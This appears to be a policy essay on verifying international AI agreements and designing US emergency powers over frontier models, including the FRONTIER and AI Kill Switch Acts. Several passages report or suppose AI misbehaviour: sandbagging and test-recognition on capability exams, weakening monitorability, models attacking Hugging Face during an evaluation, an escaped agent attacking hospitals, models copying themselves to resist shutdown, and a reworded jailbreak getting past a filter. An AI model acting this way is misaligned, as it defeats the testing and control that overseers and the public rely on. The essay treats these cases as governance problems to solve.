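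Even an on-site visit did not settle whether the ban had been broken. After a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, American and British experts toured several of its laboratories in January 1991. They saw equipment and work that they thought made sense only for weapons, but their hosts said it was for defence. Because the ban depended on purpose, the visitors had no agreed standard for judging what they saw.

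Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet programme, because a laboratory can destroy a culture in minutes and regrow it from a vial. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. In AI, large collections of chips are bulky and hard to hide, as missiles are, but a stolen copy of a model's weights is easier to hide, as a vial is.

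### What an inspector of AI could observe

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, examines how governments could turn their aims for AI into concrete, checkable claims. The four most natural kinds of claim differ greatly in how well an inspector could test them.

| Promise | What an inspector would observe | Reliability | Secrets at risk |
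|---|---|---|---|
| No more than a set number of chips at a site | Serial numbers, power supply, cooling | Good at declared sites, poor for hidden ones | The site's size and layout |
| No training run above a set size | Records of what the chips computed | Poor if the developer keeps the records, potentially good if secure hardware does | The developer's training methods |
| No model above a set test score | The model's answers | Poor against a developer or model that hides its abilities | The weights and the test questions |
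| No use for a forbidden purpose | Little beyond prompts and answers | Very poor | Customers' data and military plans |

Other states can verify which chips are at a known site by sending an inspector to compare serial numbers with a list. A site with 100,000 advanced chips also needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so its power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Finding undeclared sites is harder, and smuggled chips would not be on any list. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think an international system would probably have to monitor the relevant chip factories and register every powerful chip they make.

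A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer, called a landmark, sends it a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a landmark in Singapore takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. A smuggler could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and leave another device in Singapore to reply in its place, so the method needs chips that resist tampering. The measurement usually identifies only the country, so it reveals little.

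Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported advanced chips have been diverted. The department could choose timed signals, company statements or inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

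The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 that gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act mentions "periodic" audits, which a data centre could prepare for by moving chips out. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and New START used short-notice inspections to address the same problem. Lawmakers want to put the act into the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

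Under the act, the US government could learn where exported American chips are, but the Chinese government would learn nothing about chips inside the United States. The act is therefore a way to enforce export controls, but it does not yet let the two rivals check each other.

**The size of a training run.** A threshold on training compute is based on a countable quantity, but for now outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's count. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. Whenever the chip produces part of a result, the second processor issues a signed receipt for the operations used. Other processors add up the receipts and release only a final statement, such as that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

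Receipts can also show that a secret training run above a certain size did not happen. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the receipts account for 9 × 10²⁴ of these as customer work and idle time, at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ are left for a secret training run that month. The inspector needs to know every chip's capacity, but not what the customers were doing.

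Developers could still manipulate the count by training several smaller models separately and combining them later, so that no single run looks large. They might also bring in outside computation disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think regulators could limit these tricks with cautious thresholds and reports on what each model is for, but they concede the secure hardware could take several years to develop.

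**Results of capability tests.** Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments fear, but their results are reliable only if the model is trying. A developer that wants its model under a limit can train it to do badly on dangerous tasks, a problem that inspectors counting a missile's warheads don't face. Models may also recognise tests without being trained to, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a model hadn't changed its answers as a result. Monitoring models as they work may not solve this problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports signs from its testing of unreleased models that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

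The developer would also want to protect its weights, while the inspector would have to keep the questions secret so that nobody trains a model to fail them. Secure hardware could run the test and reveal only the score, and researchers have built prototypes of this. It's harder to keep a rival from learning something when the test concerns weapons, because a good exam on designing pathogens is also a guide to which steps are difficult.

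**Promises about use.** Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching software for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no device on the chip can detect whether the user is keeping a promise about use. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness. An inspector who read every prompt would know more, but no government will show a rival what its armed forces ask their models.

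Imperfect verification can keep rivals in an agreement if it works quickly. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a state that cheats would otherwise win 75 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.2. If fast detection cuts it to 60 percent, cheating is worth about 0.8. Petrie and colleagues reach similar break-even values with their own model. The inputs here are guesses, but the calculation shows why a chip count that takes a week may be worth more than an excellent capability test that takes six months.

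### Chips that enforce a ruleset, and chips that need a licence

Secure hardware could also block forbidden work, and governments would again have to choose between rules and discretion when designing the chips. In one design, every chip carries the same ruleset, such as a block on any training run above a set size. A chip stops working unless its owner installs an update every few months, and it accepts only updates signed by an agreed group of states. In the other design, a chip works only while it has an unexpired operating licence from some authority, which can switch off a particular owner's chips by declining to renew. The authority can't rely on sending a "stop" signal because the owner could block it.

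The licence is more useful when the danger depends on facts the chip can't observe, such as a developer's failure to pass an audit. But a common ruleset is much easier for other states to verify. They can read its code, confirm that the chips are running it, and know that it applies equally to their rival's companies and their own. To verify a licensing system, they have to know which licences the authority has issued. A licence is proof that it was issued, but Petrie and colleagues note that it is technically harder to prove that no licence was issued.

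Both designs would give someone great power. A government that controlled the licences for chips abroad could shut down a foreign economy's data centres. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest a basic set of work that a chip could always do without a licence. Writing that set would be risky, because nobody could reliably fix an error in it later. A ruleset that several rival states must approve is harder for one of them to abuse, but also harder to change in an emergency. Neither design binds a country that can make its own chips without the device.

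States that dislike both options could make temporary commitments. Each would lock its own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, such as a year, in a way that it could not undo and that other states could verify. They could take turns locking a tenth of their chips at a time, so that no state would have to lock all its chips before the others locked any.

### The case for informal understandings

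Terms that can be checked by counting take a long time to negotiate. Governments spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention. By contrast, in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty. But when Washington later accused Russia of not keeping all its pledges, there were no inspections or agreed counts to settle the dispute.

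Informal understandings can also cover things that nobody could count. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Checking that would mean examining a rival's nuclear command system, which neither government would permit. But each has its own good reasons to keep the promise, and a public statement gives officials who favour caution something to cite.

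The same reasoning supports the most recent agreement on AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

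A warning channel can do some good without verification, because the sender often gains from using it. If an American AI agent escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that the attack was not deliberate. But a government that lost control of a secret military system might prefer to say nothing, and the other side could not tell from its silence whether an incident had occurred.

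Under an informal understanding, each side has to trust the motives of the other's leaders and their successors. Under a counted limit, each side has to trust that the other has declared all its sites and that the measuring equipment gives true readings. With secure chips, each side would also have to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers, which is a serious obstacle when most of the chips come from American companies. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, and say the existing proposals need much more testing.

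### Can a state with secret exemptions prove that it complies?

Suppose an international agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a president secretly exempts one laboratory. Inspectors who read the records of computation from the laboratory's chips would still discover the run. Similarly, a presidential order could not have hidden an extra warhead from an inspector looking at the missile.

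An agreement is harder to verify when it relies on each government's reports of what it has permitted. Foreign officials know that the Commerce Department can control a company by unpublished letter and that Washington has kept its framework for testing frontier models secret. If Washington told Beijing that it had licensed no run above the limit, Beijing could reasonably suspect that it had granted an exemption in an unpublished letter. An administration that had granted no exemptions would find this suspicion almost as hard to disprove as one that had granted several.

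Other states can verify a limit even if it has exemptions, and those exemptions can be public. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous scheduled chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. The country must declare the facilities involved and admit inspectors. Supplier clubs have also published exemptions, so other members at least know what they are.

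Licensed AI chips could accept only licences that appear in a log shared by all the parties. Google's Chrome browser has applied a similar rule since 2018, rejecting new certificates that vouch for a website's identity unless the issuer has recorded them in public logs. This makes a secretly issued certificate much less useful. A licence log could conceal the laboratory's name while showing that the licence exists and how much computing power it allows. The United States could then show that it had issued three exemptions and not thirty, at least for chips that require a logged licence.

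Governments will most want secrecy for military and intelligence systems, which are also the ones their rivals fear most. An agreement that left out military data centres would therefore be easy to sign but would reassure hardly anyone. New START, by contrast, covered the weapons themselves. The United States and Russia accepted inspectors at their missile bases because the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing how they worked.

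## Can one regime combine fixed rules with room for judgement?

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a strict ban can remain in force despite a permanent exception if the exception is small and outsiders can inspect it. Emergencies are harder to provide for, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what they will require. Economists have studied one answer, the escape clause, which lets a party depart from a commitment temporarily without abandoning it.

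### Why an exception should cost something

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low and the public expects that to continue. After a very large shock the government would accept the penalty and intervene, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough to prevent it. Without the penalty, the government would overrule the banker whenever it liked, so appointing a strict one would achieve nothing.

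Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, applied similar reasoning to tariffs. Governments that sign a trade agreement can't foresee which industries will later demand protection. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement. If governments can use the clause without penalty, they use it constantly. The agreement lasts longer if a government can temporarily suspend its commitments but must accept a penalty, such as compensating its trading partners.

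The same logic applies to suspending an AI model. Suppose a suspension costs the developer and its customers 60, and the benefit to public safety is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Officials count only the safety benefit and any price they have to pay.

| Price to officials | Share of cases in which they suspend | Average net benefit per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −10 |
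| 30 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 60 | 40% | 8 |
| 90 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Over 100 | None | 0 |

The best price for a suspension equals the harm it does to others. These figures assume that the price benefits somebody, as compensation would benefit a developer. If officials instead spent 60 in wasted effort, the average result would fall from 8 to −16. The price should therefore be something useful, such as better evidence or a proper explanation.

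### Settling ordinary cases in advance

Most cases are not emergencies, and officials can use a general licence to decide them as a class instead of one at a time. With a safe harbour, the government takes the same approach to penalties, promising that companies meeting published conditions won't face a particular punishment or lawsuit. Under both, officials can still judge everyone else case by case. Both fail when a dangerous case meets the conditions, because the government has already promised not to act.

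The U.S. House of Representatives' bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) contains a safe harbour for auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. If a disaster followed, victims could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, which the bill rules out for any auditor that followed the regulations. This protection should attract firms to a risky business, but an auditor that carefully carried out an inadequate plan would have little to fear from victims. Its main worry would be losing its licence, which the government would have to revoke if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe through the auditor's own failings.

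A rebuttable presumption, like the one the EU attaches to models above its compute threshold, determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive, so the choice of presumption may matter more than the arguments officials hear later. The presumption would amount to a ban if officials accepted no evidence against it, and it would accomplish very little if they accepted a standard letter.

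### Orders that expire

In April 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observed that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model widely. By June, the Commerce Department had found a way to restrict Anthropic's models through export controls. In July, members of Congress proposed two emergency powers designed for AI, one in the FRONTIER Act and the other in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

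| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or unintentionally killing at least 10 people |
| Systems covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than $100 million of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the technology |
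| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No end date |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours |
| Appeal to a court | After a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Because a FRONTIER Act order has an expiry date, it would end if officials did nothing, whereas an AI Kill Switch Act order would continue. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company's petition would also fail automatically if the department didn't answer it within five days.

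The FRONTIER Act also makes a long restriction harder to impose than a short one. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. But the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and renewal can become routine, as it did with the Lukoil licence, which was reissued ten times.

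By the logic of escape clauses, the first 45 days place too little burden on the Secretary. The Secretary would have to notify congressional committees within three days but wouldn't have to publish a provisional order. Until a final order followed, a developer could go to court only to argue that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no judge would examine the evidence. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without that review. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order without materially different facts, though a new jailbreak might qualify.

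The bill would make this procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised orders, but an official could avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as foreign military use. Informal requests, like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, would probably continue too. The bill makes improper restrictions unenforceable, but the government doesn't need to enforce a request that a company has accepted.

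The bill also does not settle the factual dispute from June, when Anthropic said that other public models could do what Fable had done. The bill counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available", which seems to favour the developer. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only to sources other than AI models.

The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers with this ability will be able to sell to more demanding customers, because "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". The emergency power is narrower and could not have been used against Fable's jailbreak, which was a dangerous capability but not yet an incident.

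The bill might not cover the event that preceded it. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, OpenAI had just disclosed that its models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The bill excludes incidents within "structured testing". OpenAI could say the attack was part of a test, and officials could reply that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment. Semafor also points out that capable models may resist being switched off, for example by copying themselves elsewhere, so a legal duty to have a switch doesn't guarantee it will work.

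Neither bill has become law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both bills will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. In October, Baird's *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026) described Congress and the President as far from consensus on the government's role and proposed a bipartisan commission to work out solutions.

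### Reasons, reviews and registers

When a regulator publishes its reasons for a decision about one company, other companies can use them as guidance. A FRONTIER Act order would have to describe the conduct that created the risk, state what would end the order, and name any corrective action that could help. If the Secretary published those terms, other developers could learn from them, as they could not from Anthropic's settlement in June. But the bill lets the Secretary redact security-sensitive passages, which may be the useful ones. Precedents also become outdated quickly when developers replace their models every few months.

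Automatic reviews are meant to keep thresholds from becoming outdated, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Commerce would have to review the number every two years, with the aim of covering models that present catastrophic risk and leaving out those that don't. It would also have to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires officials to update its definitions every year, without specifying a direction.

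*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives a good example of why agencies should be able to update definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but several times that amount would still be far below the threshold.

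A review every year or two may still be too slow if AI systems take over more AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers report confidentially on this automation every quarter, and report any material change within four business days. Officials could then review a threshold when something changes instead of waiting for a scheduled date, though they could also read the report and do nothing. A stronger version would lower the threshold by a fixed proportion each year unless officials published a reason not to.

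A public register of exceptions leaves officials free to grant them but makes favouritism easier to see. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while refusing the Democratic National Committee the same status. A register would expose that quickly, and the expected embarrassment would be one deterrent. However, it wouldn't record exceptions arranged informally, such as by telephone.

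### Courts and free speech

A judge or auditor can more easily check whether a company followed a procedure than whether its model is safe. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, build on this kind of check by proposing that companies develop and deploy frontier models under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. Such constraints can help auditors catch a developer that skipped its tests, but they help less when the tests were run and missed the danger.

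Independence is another difficulty. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests a commission of perhaps five members, ideally protected from political pressure, but thinks the Constitution probably does not let Congress protect them from removal by the President. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it would be politically damaging.

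Courts are more independent, and free-speech cases already give them criteria to apply. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, which was the basis for the ruling against encryption licensing in *Bernstein*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is a sensible precaution, because without those protections a court could strike down the whole licensing system during the emergency that made the system necessary.

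The *Bernstein* judges took their three conditions (a short deadline, prompt court review and a censor that has to prove its case) from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The FRONTIER Act partly meets them. It sets deadlines and makes the Secretary justify a provisional order at a hearing, but an officer the Secretary chooses can run that hearing. The developer, not the government, then has to start the court case, and can do so only after a final order. If judges treated weights as speech, these provisions would be vulnerable.

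### Too much power or too little?

Winter and Bullock would rather the government build its ability to regulate than regulate heavily now. They recommend almost unlimited spending on expert staff, testing and secure reporting. They also recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. These measures would cost companies little. For example, under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never completed, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months.

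They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic persuaded them that a government can use the powers it needs in a real emergency to punish a company. To guard against overreach by stronger regulators, they call for oversight from Congress and the White House, but that is a weak safeguard when the White House is directing the action. The events of June, two months after their essay, also suggest that a government without a suitable emergency power may stretch an existing one that doesn't fit. A limited power could therefore protect companies better than no new law, provided it actually replaces the older powers.

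Others distrust any form of licensing. Leicht's *Locked Down* predicts a clash between security officials, who see widely available powerful AI as a threat to the state, and people who find the likely government response almost as appalling. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that Washington turned to its strongest trade and sanctions tools over smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American models, not over open weights themselves. The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. Voluntary terms avoid a formal licence, but the GPT-5.6 case showed that a company may feel unable to refuse them.

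Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory government testing before release. Under this proposal, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, would allow the release of safe models and block dangerous ones. Third Way concedes that direct regulation has drawbacks, and testing would delay every harmless model. But an emergency order works only if someone discovers the danger in time.

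The FRONTIER Act's order could apply to a model during development, which addresses part of this criticism. It couldn't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous, unless the model was derived from one already under an order. Even then, the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them, so an unconnected company that had copied the model's abilities would not be bound.

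### A 14-day order, day by day

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model for 14 days if it scores at least 60 out of 100 on a government exam about biological weapons. The threshold and general topics are public, but the questions are secret. The Secretary must publish written reasons, with sensitive details in a classified annex. A judge must rule within seven days of a challenge, and the order lapses unless the Secretary renews it based on new evidence.

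On day 0, university researchers find a jailbreak that makes a popular model help with dangerous laboratory work. The model runs only on its developer's servers. The researchers alert the developer and Commerce.

On day 1, government testers repeat the technique and give the model the exam, and it scores 74. Chance could plausibly move the score on an exam of this length about nine points either way, so the result is clearly above 60. Commerce gives the developer one day to fix the problem.

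On day 2, the developer's new filter stops the original technique but not a reworded version. The Secretary orders the developer to block advanced biology questions from users whose identity it hasn't checked, and leaves the rest of the service running. The public part of the order gives the score and ends the restriction once the model scores below 60 under the testers' attacks. The annex, which contains the technique and the questions, goes to the court, congressional committees and company staff with security clearances. By day 3, rival developers have read the public part and begun checking their own models.

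On day 4, the developer challenges the order in court, arguing that textbooks and other models offer similar help. A scientist with a security clearance advises the judge, who considers whether the score is genuine and whether the order is broader than the danger requires. On day 10, the judge upholds the order but exempts hospitals and universities that the developer can identify.

Meanwhile, officials look for better evidence than an exam score. They ask 40 biology students to plan a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Of the 20 who use the model, 12 succeed, compared with 4 of the 20 who work without it. That is a difference of 40 percentage points, but with groups this small the real effect could plausibly be from about 12 to 68 points. If the Secretary wanted to renew the order, the judge would have to decide whether this evidence was enough.

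On day 14, an improved filter lowers the score to 57, so the Secretary has to lift the order. Another set of questions might easily have produced a 62. The fixed line gives the developer certainty, but the public gets a model that officials can't reliably distinguish from one that fails. If the filter had lowered the score only to 66, the order would still have lapsed at the end of day 16 unless the Secretary had signed a renewal.

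This design works fairly well for a familiar danger in a model that its developer can switch off. The order on day 2 would have come too late if the developer had already published the weights. The law could therefore require the exam before anyone publishes weights, and leave other releases to emergency orders. That would apply Third Way's approach only to open-weight releases, where the free-speech objection is also strongest. The current federal framework apparently does the opposite, since Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that it excludes open-weight models.

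The published trigger would also miss dangers that its drafters hadn't imagined. A model that learned to copy itself between data centres could score zero on a biology exam. A catch-all clause would cover that model, but it would also restore the discretion that the trigger was supposed to limit. Congress could make the clause harder to use, for instance by making any order under it expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it.

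Developers would learn to aim for 59, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to score just under the chip limit. A flaw that took six months to repair would need 12 renewals, and by the tenth the judge might be approving them out of habit. The sequence began because university researchers found and reported the jailbreak. If the developer had discovered the same ability in a model only its staff used, and had kept quiet, the 14 days would never have started.
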